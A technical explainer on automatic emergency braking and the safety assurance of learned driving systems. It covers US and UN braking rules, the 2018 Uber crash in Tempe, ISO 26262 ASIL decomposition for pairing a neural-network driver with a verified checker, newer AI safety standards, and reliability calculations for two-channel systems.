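Automatic emergency braking also triggers falsely in lorries. Truck drivers told US regulators that their lorries had braked for the shadow of a bridge and for guardrails on a bend, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner lorries since May 2023, after 18 complaints. In some of these cases, the lorry came to a complete stop in its lane.

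Complaints are a poor measure of how often automatic emergency braking activates needlessly. Many drivers never report a brief brake application, and others may report an activation as needless because they overlooked a real hazard. To calculate a rate, investigators would need the carmakers' records of every activation and evidence of what was in front of the car each time.

### Rules on speed and false activation

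In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking (AEB), pedestrian AEB and collision warnings on new light vehicles. AEB must operate at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and 45 mph (72 km/h) for pedestrians, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The track tests with a vehicle ahead reach only about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026).

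In these tests the car must not touch the target. When the target is a stationary car, the test driver does nothing at speeds up to 80 km/h. At higher speeds the driver brakes, but too weakly to avoid the collision alone. With the figures used earlier, a car at 80 km/h has to start braking about 1.7 s before the collision, half a second before the last moment when steering could avoid it. The standard therefore requires AEB to act while some drivers would still be planning to swerve.

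To limit needless braking, the standard includes two false-activation tests that the Department of Transportation proposed in 2023. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches, because steel reflects radar strongly. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. In both, the car travels at 80 km/h, and its automatic braking must stay below about 0.25 g. The tests don't cover the variety of shadows, bridges and bends on real roads, so a system could pass both and still brake needlessly in traffic.

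Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency clarified the rules on warning lights and sounds, corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction, and denied the other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' US trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the amended rule. In a January 2025 notice with the same title, NHTSA (2025) postponed the amendments' effective date. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, concluded that the litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers facing uncertainty.

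On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. It cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on unnecessary braking and its dangers. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

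Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The test results support NHTSA's claim that current systems fall short, but they don't show that two more years will close the gap, since a deadline gives carmakers one reason to improve their systems.

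UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, covers lower speeds than FMVSS 127. AEB must operate between 10 and 60 km/h for cars ahead and between 20 and 60 km/h for pedestrians, though near the top of these ranges the car may still hit the target at a reduced speed. Most of this range lies below the speed at which braking and steering conflict, so the regulation requires less early braking than FMVSS 127 does. It applies to any car that has AEB, but each government decides whether cars must have it, and the European Union requires it.

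An amendment to UN R152 in force since September 2021 improved the assessment of robustness against false reactions and added provisions on automatic deactivation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. Another amendment introduced tests with a bicycle. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) also covers cars, pedestrians and bicycles. China published a mandatory standard for light vehicles, GB 39901-2025, to replace a voluntary one from 2021.

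### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit four-lane road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

NTSB investigators reconstructed what the software did. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop comfortably, but never classified her as a pedestrian:

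| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
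| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

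The software then used most of its remaining time on a deliberate one-second pause, called action suppression. Uber had programmed this pause at the start of any emergency because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software did not brake while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over, and it did not alert the operator that the pause had begun. Afterwards it could brake at up to 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If it could not avoid the collision within these limits, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

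The limit on how quickly braking could build up made a large difference to the achievable impact speed. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. The car actually hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

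The operator was therefore the only effective safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

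The Volvo's own AEB, City Safety, was off because Uber's system deactivated it whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Without any reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

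This result is probably optimistic. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and its simulated car slowed by more than 33 mph in the three collisions, although the NTSB says City Safety could reduce speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. The car's recorded speed was also right at the limit of the pedestrian function. Even a smaller reduction, though, would have made the impact much less severe.

The simulated AEB braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so earlier recognition was a small part of its advantage. It braked immediately and hard, and its warning came more than two seconds before Uber's alert.

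### Two systems that can brake

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for switching off the factory system. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each radar could misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands from Volvo's AEB and commands from Uber's software.

Both problems could be solved, since Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving after the crash. The NTSB found that this added a layer of safety redundancy, and that removing it had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Before the crash, Uber had switched off a mature checker whenever its experimental doer was in control, and its own software did not replace all of the checker's functions.

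A car in which two systems can brake needs a priority rule in the brake module. The simplest rule is to apply the stronger of the two braking commands, as RSS applies the strictest limit when several vehicles are nearby. The checker can then brake even when the doer does not, and the doer cannot cancel that braking.

This rule does not settle every conflict. If the doer is steering around an obstacle when AEB brakes fully, the tyres may not have enough grip for both, and the car may hit the obstacle. Thresholds chosen for human drivers also may not suit a computer, which may pass parked cars more closely and react faster. Developers could let AEB act later than it would with a human driver, but it must still act early enough to compensate for a doer that does nothing.

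## ASIL decomposition and the standards argument for the pair

A carmaker that adds a checker must decide how rigorously to develop it and how much less rigour the doer then needs. The car industry sets both levels using the ASIL scale in ISO 26262, its standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software. The scale runs from ASIL A, which requires the least strict methods, to ASIL D, which requires the strictest. A rating of QM means that ordinary quality management is enough.

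### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Engineers list what could go wrong in particular driving situations and rate each combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and measures how well the driver or other people nearby can still avoid the harm. At C3, they usually can't.

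*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the standard's table for converting the three ratings into an ASIL. In that table, ratings that add up to 10 give ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower is QM.

Suppose a car fails to brake for the end of a motorway traffic jam. The severity is S3 and the exposure is E4. If the engineers judge that most drivers would notice and brake in time, they may choose C2, which gives 9 points and ASIL C. A driverless car has no driver to brake, so controllability becomes C3 and the same failure is rated ASIL D.

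Carmakers can also lower an ASIL by restricting where the car drives, for instance by keeping it out of snowy regions. If a hazard arises only on snow and the restriction cuts its exposure from E4 to E2, its rating drops from ASIL D to ASIL B.

The engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as "the car must not drive into an obstacle in its path". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the goal takes the hazard's ASIL and that every requirement derived from the goal inherits it. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their ASILs. Everything between the camera and the brakes, including any neural network, therefore starts at ASIL D.

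For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Borg, Englund and colleagues reviewed the research and held six workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They concluded that the source-code reviews and exhaustive coverage tests ISO 26262 relies on do not work for deep networks. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies decomposition as the only way to lower a learned component's ASIL after the hazard analysis.

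### Splitting one requirement between two elements

ASIL decomposition lets two redundant elements share a requirement, each with a lower ASIL than the requirement itself. The standard permits these splits:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
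| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original.

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal, shown because decomposition does not relax every requirement. For B(D) + B(D), engineers develop each element with ASIL B methods but integrate and test the combination at ASIL D. The limit on random hardware failures for the whole system also stays the same.

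According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), an ASIL decomposition is valid only if each element can satisfy the original requirement by itself and the two elements are sufficiently independent. If one element detects cars and the other detects pedestrians, neither can avoid every obstacle by itself, so both remain at ASIL D.

Independence in ISO 26262 means that no cascading failure can spread from one element to the other, and that no common-cause failure can defeat both. Engineers show this with an analysis of dependent failures:

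1. They list everything the two elements share, such as a power supply, a clock, memory, sensors, software libraries and design tools.
2. For each item, they work out whether one fault in it could disable both elements, or let one element disturb the other.
3. They remove the shared item, add a protective measure, or show that the fault is harmless.

Cascading failures are a practical concern because carmakers run software of different levels side by side. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) describes a real automotive application in which 41% of the software components are QM. The tasks that repeat every 5 milliseconds include both QM and ASIL D tasks. A QM task that runs too long could delay an ASIL D task on the same processor unless the operating system or a hypervisor enforces the time limits.

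### The learned doer at QM and the checker at ASIL D

The split D(D) + QM(D) suits a learned doer because it requires no ISO 26262 safety methods for the network. The other two ASIL D splits would leave the network at ASIL A or higher, and ASIL B already calls for code inspection and coverage measurement. With D(D) + QM(D), the checker and fallback must meet ASIL D in full. The arrangement is the same in aviation under F3269, where every component that bounds a level A function must meet level A.

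This split gives the carmaker no credit for the doer. The checker must meet the safety goal even if the network always proposes the worst command its output range allows, which is what the Simplex proof assumes. The argument therefore covers only goals that the checker can decide by itself:

| Safety goal | Can the checker and fallback meet it alone? |
|---|---|
| Do not command a collision course | Yes, if the checker's information about obstacles also meets ASIL D |
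| Do not drive too fast to stop within the visible distance | Yes, with the car's speed, the sensor range and a safe assumption about grip |
| Do not brake hard without a reason | Only if the checker can tell that the road is clear |
| Follow a police officer's hand signals | No, unless the checker understands the signals |
| Drive correctly | No |

A checker that could determine whether any manoeuvre was correct would need a model of traffic as good as the doer's. It would be just as hard to verify as the doer, and engineers could use it to drive the car instead.

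The argument for the pair can omit a safety goal, such as preventing needless braking. If the brake module always applies the stronger braking command, the checker cannot release brakes that the doer has applied, so a QM doer could brake hard for a shadow. If engineers rated the resulting rear-end collision S2, E4 and C2, which makes it ASIL B, they would need a second limit, developed to ASIL B, that allows hard braking only when an independent sensor confirms an obstacle. However, a network that correctly recognises a pedestrian whom the other sensor has missed could then brake only gently.

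The fallback needs the same rigour as the checker. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* notes that the standard was written mainly with functions in mind that become safe when they switch off. If power steering fails, for example, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. A driverless car at 108 km/h has no safe "off" state, so the fallback, its sensors, its power supply and the brakes must keep working after the fault that triggered the takeover.

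The checker's perception is the hardest part to bring to ASIL D. If the checker reads the driving network's list of obstacles, that network becomes part of the ASIL D element and can no longer be rated QM, and the design also fails the independence requirement. The guard for TransFuser v6 has this weakness everywhere except in its radar channel. The proven lidar step in Perception Simplex comes closer to meeting the requirements for decomposition, but only for the obstacles and weather its conditions allow.

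### The safety cage

The idea of using decomposition this way dates from 2011, the year ISO 26262 first appeared. In *Safe automotive software*, Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) warned that safety certification could be very complex or even impossible for driver-assistance systems that steer or brake by themselves and depend on complex software. They proposed a reference architecture with "adaptive software safety cages" that engineers could verify formally. Combined with data from several sensors, the cages would reduce the safety requirements on the control software. The paper's citation of Sha (2001) links the proposal to Simplex.

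Borg and colleagues describe the cage as an independent mechanism that continuously monitors sensor data and divides the car's possible states into a valid area and an invalid one that can lead to hazards. When the function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers an emergency stop or reduces what the function may do. The cage counts as functionally redundant to the controller, so the controller could stay at QM while the much simpler cage took the higher ASIL.

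Adler and colleagues later developed a similar mechanism called a safety supervisor. They added a four-step method for finding the most dangerous combinations of behaviour and situation and building a supervisor for each. This makes the supervisors simpler, but leaves no protection against combinations that the analysis misses.

Borg and colleagues recommended that the car industry use safety cages and simulated test cases for the whole system. Their evidence is expert opinion and a literature review, so it shows that the approach appealed to engineers who had to apply ISO 26262, but not that cages reduced crashes.

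### What ISO 26262 leaves open

ISO 26262 already lists error-detection methods that a checker could use, including range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that most such mechanisms can work as well for learned components as for programmed ones.

However, the standard covers faults, while most of a learned function's errors are insufficiencies. An ASIL D rating is evidence that a checker's code and hardware match the specification, not that the specification covers every hazard. The dependent-failure analysis is limited in the same way, since engineers can show that the doer and checker have separate computers and power supplies even if low sun blinds the cameras of both.

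Borg and colleagues reviewed one way around this, proposed by Spanfelner and colleagues. Any model of the surroundings is a simplification and will sometimes be inadequate, so Spanfelner and colleagues accept such failures in the main function and add other measures that still meet the safety goal. A checker can be one of these measures, but the developer must show that it remains adequate when the model fails, and ISO 26262 provides no method for showing this.

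The law does not make ISO 26262 compulsory either. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, notes that the standard is neither an EU nor a UN regulation, so vehicle approval does not depend on it. Carmakers follow it partly because they must sell safe products.

### What the newer documents ask for

ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies. Developers search for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an overturned lorry, that lead to hazardous behaviour. They then improve the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. A checker counts as an improvement if it rejects the doer's proposals under those conditions. Developers must also look for conditions that mislead the checker, including ones that cause needless braking. ISO 21448 has no integrity levels, so a carmaker cannot use a D(D) + QM(D) split to remove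 the learned doer from this analysis.

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, partly addresses this omission. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers first decide which parts of the system remain under ISO 26262 and which fall under ISO/PAS 8800. In a Simplex design, a conventionally programmed checker would remain under ISO 26262 and the network would fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

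The developer then derives safety requirements for the network. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs to this step, which include the requirements that the wider system assigns to the network, a definition of the situations the network may face, and insufficiencies that appear in operation. The checker reduces the requirements assigned to the network but does not eliminate them. For example, if the checker prevents collisions with solid obstacles, the network may still be responsible for giving way to an ambulance.

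According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle includes monitoring in operation. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) claims that its monitors, generated automatically from formal specifications, can act as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and support several clauses of ISO/PAS 8800. This claim comes from the monitors' developers, not from an independent assessor. The monitors can also enforce only what the specifications contain.

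These standards are even harder to apply to large language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles and identifies response time as one of two main problems. A checker can help with slow responses because it can run on its own schedule and brake while the model is still computing.

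ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes the pair most directly, though it is written for industry in general. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The second case describes a learned doer with a conventional checker. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

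Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements but is unfinished. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses, and developers are to apply it together with the functional-safety standard for their field. For a car, that is ISO 26262. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

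UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists neural network problems such as adversarial inputs and varying outputs, and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. A developer may base a claim on a checker but must then support every step of the argument, including the checker's perception and the fallback's ability to recover. An ASIL D rating for the checker would support only the step about faults.

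### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). They come as two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect through each country's own rule-making, including in the United States. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

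The draft ADS regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the main duties. The system must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects, comply with traffic law and have safe fallback strategies. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, and regulators check that the manufacturer's scenarios cover the foreseeable conditions.

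Nothing in this list requires a checker, but a manufacturer can use one to support its claim about collisions, and the fallback requirement fits a Simplex design well. The duty to comply with traffic law covers much that a collision checker cannot decide, so the safety case also needs evidence about the doer, such as simulation and road tests. A developer who treated the network as QM and provided no further evidence about it could not meet this duty.

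### Can two learned channels share an ASIL?

Some researchers want to use learned components on both sides of a decomposition. A B(D) + B(D) split between two networks would avoid the need for a verified conventional checker, which is attractive because conventional perception is weak. ISO 26262 does not forbid such a split, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* points out that developers can make networks differ in both model type and training data.

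*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* proposes at least three networks, each with a different model, different data and a different development team. Each would also have its own mechanisms to detect its failures and stop its output. The paper suggests that an error in one network could then count as a "safe fault", a hardware term for a fault that does not significantly raise the risk of violating a safety goal. This would require the networks to work independently.

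*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) moves the redundancy inside a single large model. Separate encoders convert the data from each type of sensor into a common numerical format, and the model combines the results. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder can still supply information. The paper likens the encoders to redundant subsystems under decomposition, and the combining step to the voting circuits in conventional safety systems.

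The encoders meet neither of ISO 26262's conditions for ASIL decomposition. Each encoder produces only an intermediate representation, so it cannot by itself meet a requirement such as "do not command a collision course". The shared parts that combine the representations and turn them into driving commands are a single point of failure. In a conventional design, engineers would develop the voter to ASIL D, but here another learned component fills that role.

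The implementation Kirchner and colleagues outline is even less independent. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, aligns the two, and processes the combined data with one network. A calibration error between the sensors would corrupt the result before any redundancy could help. They report no measurements and leave verifying that the representations are independent to future work. The paper is therefore a useful proposal for tolerating a broken sensor, but it does not yet support a lower ASIL.

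A British-Japanese project had already set a stricter condition for this kind of redundancy. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise developers not to assume that failures are independent and to estimate their correlation, from experimental data where possible. They support using diversity to reduce the trust placed in one network, and recommend considering safety monitors for the same purpose. The measurements described earlier support their caution, since even camera and lidar networks missed the same objects more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

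Even if the two networks were independent, each would have to reach ASIL B in a B(D) + B(D) split, and two QM networks cannot share an ASIL D requirement however different they are. Developers would have to argue that evidence gathered under ISO/PAS 8800, such as data coverage and robustness tests, is equivalent to the code reviews and coverage measurements that ISO 26262 expects at that level. With a conventional checker at ASIL D, they would not have to make that argument for the network, but the checker would still need sensors whose errors do not coincide with the doer's.

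## Missed hazards, needless interventions and the reliability of the pair

An ASIL describes how rigorously engineers developed a checker, but not how often the car will crash with it. That rate depends on four quantities:

crash rate = D × m + N × h

- D is the number of dangerous proposals the doer makes per hour.
- m is the chance that the checker misses a proposal, given that it is dangerous.
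- N is the number of needless interventions per hour.
- h is the chance that a needless intervention causes a crash.

The formula assumes that the fallback prevents the crash whenever the checker catches a dangerous proposal. If the fallback fails in a share f of these takeovers, the formula needs an additional term, D × (1 − m) × f.

### The miss rate that counts

Suppose the doer proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1% of these proposals. Missed hazards then cause a crash about once in a million hours. If the fallback also fails in 2% of takeovers, the car crashes about once in 336,000 hours.

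The checker's 1% miss rate has to apply to the doer's own errors. A test in which the checker misses one of a hundred ordinary obstacles does not establish this, because the doer rarely drives into ordinary obstacles. Many of the doer's dangerous proposals come from scenes that are hard to perceive, and the checker may also perceive those scenes poorly.

Suppose 20% of the doer's errors come from a perception fault that the checker shares. The checker misses all of these and 1% of the rest, so m is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 20.8%. A dangerous proposal then gets through about once in 48,000 hours. Much smaller shares also matter:

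| Share of the doer's errors with a shared cause | Hours per missed hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 503,000 |
| 5% | 168,000 |
| 20% | 48,000 |

With a 20% share, a checker that made no other mistakes would still miss a hazard every 50,000 hours. Giving it a different source of information about the road would help far more than improving its logic. The 20% figure is plausible, since the lidar detector in the earlier comparison missed 28% of the nearby objects that the camera detector had missed.

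### False alarms at ten checks a second

A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, it intervenes needlessly about every 28 hours. The doer proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, so there are 360 needless interventions for every dangerous proposal.

If one needless intervention in 10,000 causes a crash, needless interventions cause one crash every 278,000 hours. That is more than three times the rate of crashes from missed hazards when the checker shares no faults with the doer.

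The calculation treats each false alarm as a separate event, but consecutive checks see almost the same scene. If a shadow typically triggers ten false alarms in a row, they cause only one intervention, and the interval between interventions grows to about 280 hours. Engineers therefore have to count interventions as well as false alarms. They can also require several alarms in a row before a takeover, as Argus does, but this delays the reaction.

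### Where to set the envelope

Tightening the safety envelope makes the checker miss fewer hazards and intervene needlessly more often. Engineers can plot the two error rates against each other for every possible setting, which gives a trade-off curve. The settings below are invented, but they show a typical pattern. The doer makes 100 dangerous proposals per million hours, and one needless intervention in 10,000 causes a crash:

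| Envelope | Hazards missed | Needless interventions | Crashes from misses, per million hours | Crashes from needless interventions, per million hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | every 1,000 hours | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Medium | 2% | every 200 hours | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Tight | 1% | every 28 hours | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Very tight | 0.8% | every 5 hours | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |

Moving from a medium to a tight envelope prevents one crash and causes about three others. The gains shrink as the envelope tightens because the checker cannot respond to hazards its sensors have missed, while more and more harmless situations exceed the limits.

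The best setting also depends on how severe the crashes are. A crash caused by a needless stop is usually a rear-end collision, while a missed hazard may kill a pedestrian. If engineers count a crash from a needless intervention as a tenth as bad as one from a missed hazard, the tight envelope becomes the best of the four.

The better the doer, the looser the envelope should be. If the doer makes only 10 dangerous proposals per million hours, the car has 10 crashes in that time without a checker and about 20 with the very tight envelope. Unlike a change to the envelope, a better sensor can reduce missed hazards and needless interventions at the same time.

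### A simple channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a complex channel paired with a simple one that engineers can verify. The work came from the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code. No one thought it plausible to claim that this software was free of faults, so the system was required to have at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The backup system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults at all.

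Assessors cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels, because both tend to fail on the same hard demands. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different probability for the simple channel, the probability that it is imperfect. A perfect channel never commits a critical failure, however long it runs. Their bound is

P(the pair fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

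where p_A is the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The proof goes as follows:

1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B always works.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on this demand therefore gives no information about it.
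4. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore p_A × p_B.

The bound doesn't need the two channels to fail independently, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

In practice, assessors must estimate both probabilities, and doubt about one can raise doubt about the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults the channels share, which gives approximately C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates.

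With their example values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this dependence between beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where they consider a simple channel that is "quasi-perfect".

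### The bound for a doer and a checker

A doer drives continuously instead of waiting for a demand, so Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates for systems of this kind:

missed hazards per hour ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

needless interventions per hour ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2

- M₁ and M₂ are the rates of each error caused by parts that the doer and checker share, such as sensors.
- F_A is the doer's rate of dangerous failures from all other causes.
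- P_B1 is the probability that the checker has a fault that can make it miss a hazard.
- P_B2 is the probability that it has a fault that can cause needless interventions, and F_B2 is the rate of such interventions if it does.

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the total risk by multiplying each failure rate by the cost of that kind of failure and adding the results. A good doer reduces the rate of missed hazards, but only the checker and the shared parts affect the rate of needless interventions. They therefore consider 10⁻³ a useful value for P_B1, but suggest that P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if a needless intervention is costly. P_B2 can be higher if failure-free tests show that F_B2 is small.

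With the earlier figures, M₁ is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, F_A is 8 × 10⁻⁵ and P_B1 is 0.01, which again gives one missed hazard in 48,000 hours. Here, though, the 1% is the chance that the checker's design contains a relevant fault, which every car of the same model would share. Apart from shared causes, there is a 99% chance that no hazard gets past any checker in the fleet. For the remaining 1%, the bound covers the worst case, in which the checkers miss every hazard.

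### When a driving checker qualifies

Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which the main problem lay outside the monitor's code. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks still held plenty. An independent monitor could detect the low level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The designers had probably added this rule to prevent false alarms. It meant that the checker was ignored while the doer appeared to be working, which breaks the first of Sha's conditions.

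On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor received roll rates above 40 degrees per second and treated them as physically implausible, and therefore as evidence of a failed data connection. The roll rates were real, and the automatic reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor had worked as specified, but an implausible reading was not a reliable sign of a failed connection.

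Littlewood and Rushby conclude that assessors cannot classify the link between a monitored property and the real event as simply perfect or imperfect. The link may hold in one situation and fail in another, so assessors have to measure its reliability. In driving, a small program can test without error whether the gap on the object list is shorter than the stopping distance, but assessors have to measure how reliably the object list matches the road.

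A driving checker can therefore support a claim of possible perfection if:

- its logic is small enough to verify completely, like the 32-line certificate checker described earlier;
- it tests a property from the vehicle's safety case, such as being able to stop in time, rather than the doer's software requirements, which may themselves be wrong;
- the doer cannot switch it off or overrule it;
- engineers estimate the reliability of its sensors and traffic assumptions separately.

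A learned checker fails the first of these conditions. Assessors then have two complex channels and need to know how often both fail together.

For a verified checker, m is at most about q + P_B1, where q is the probability that the checker has wrong information about the road, given that the doer has erred. Proving the code correct reduces only P_B1.

### What driving data can show

To show with 95% confidence that missed hazards cause less than one crash in a million hours, a developer needs about three million hours without such a crash. Estimating D and m separately appears to require much less testing. About 30,000 hours without a dangerous proposal would show that D is below one in 10,000 hours, and 299 simulated dangerous proposals without a miss would show that m is below 1%. Each claim carries a 5% doubt, so confidence in the combined bound of one crash in a million hours is at least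 90%. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for such cases.

The estimate of m is useful only if the simulated proposals resemble the doer's real errors. Collecting 299 real errors on the road, at one per 10,000 hours, would again take about three million hours.

Verification can also reduce the amount of driving needed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine road data with what assessors already believe about the car, for example because engineers have verified its safety subsystem. They use the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief.

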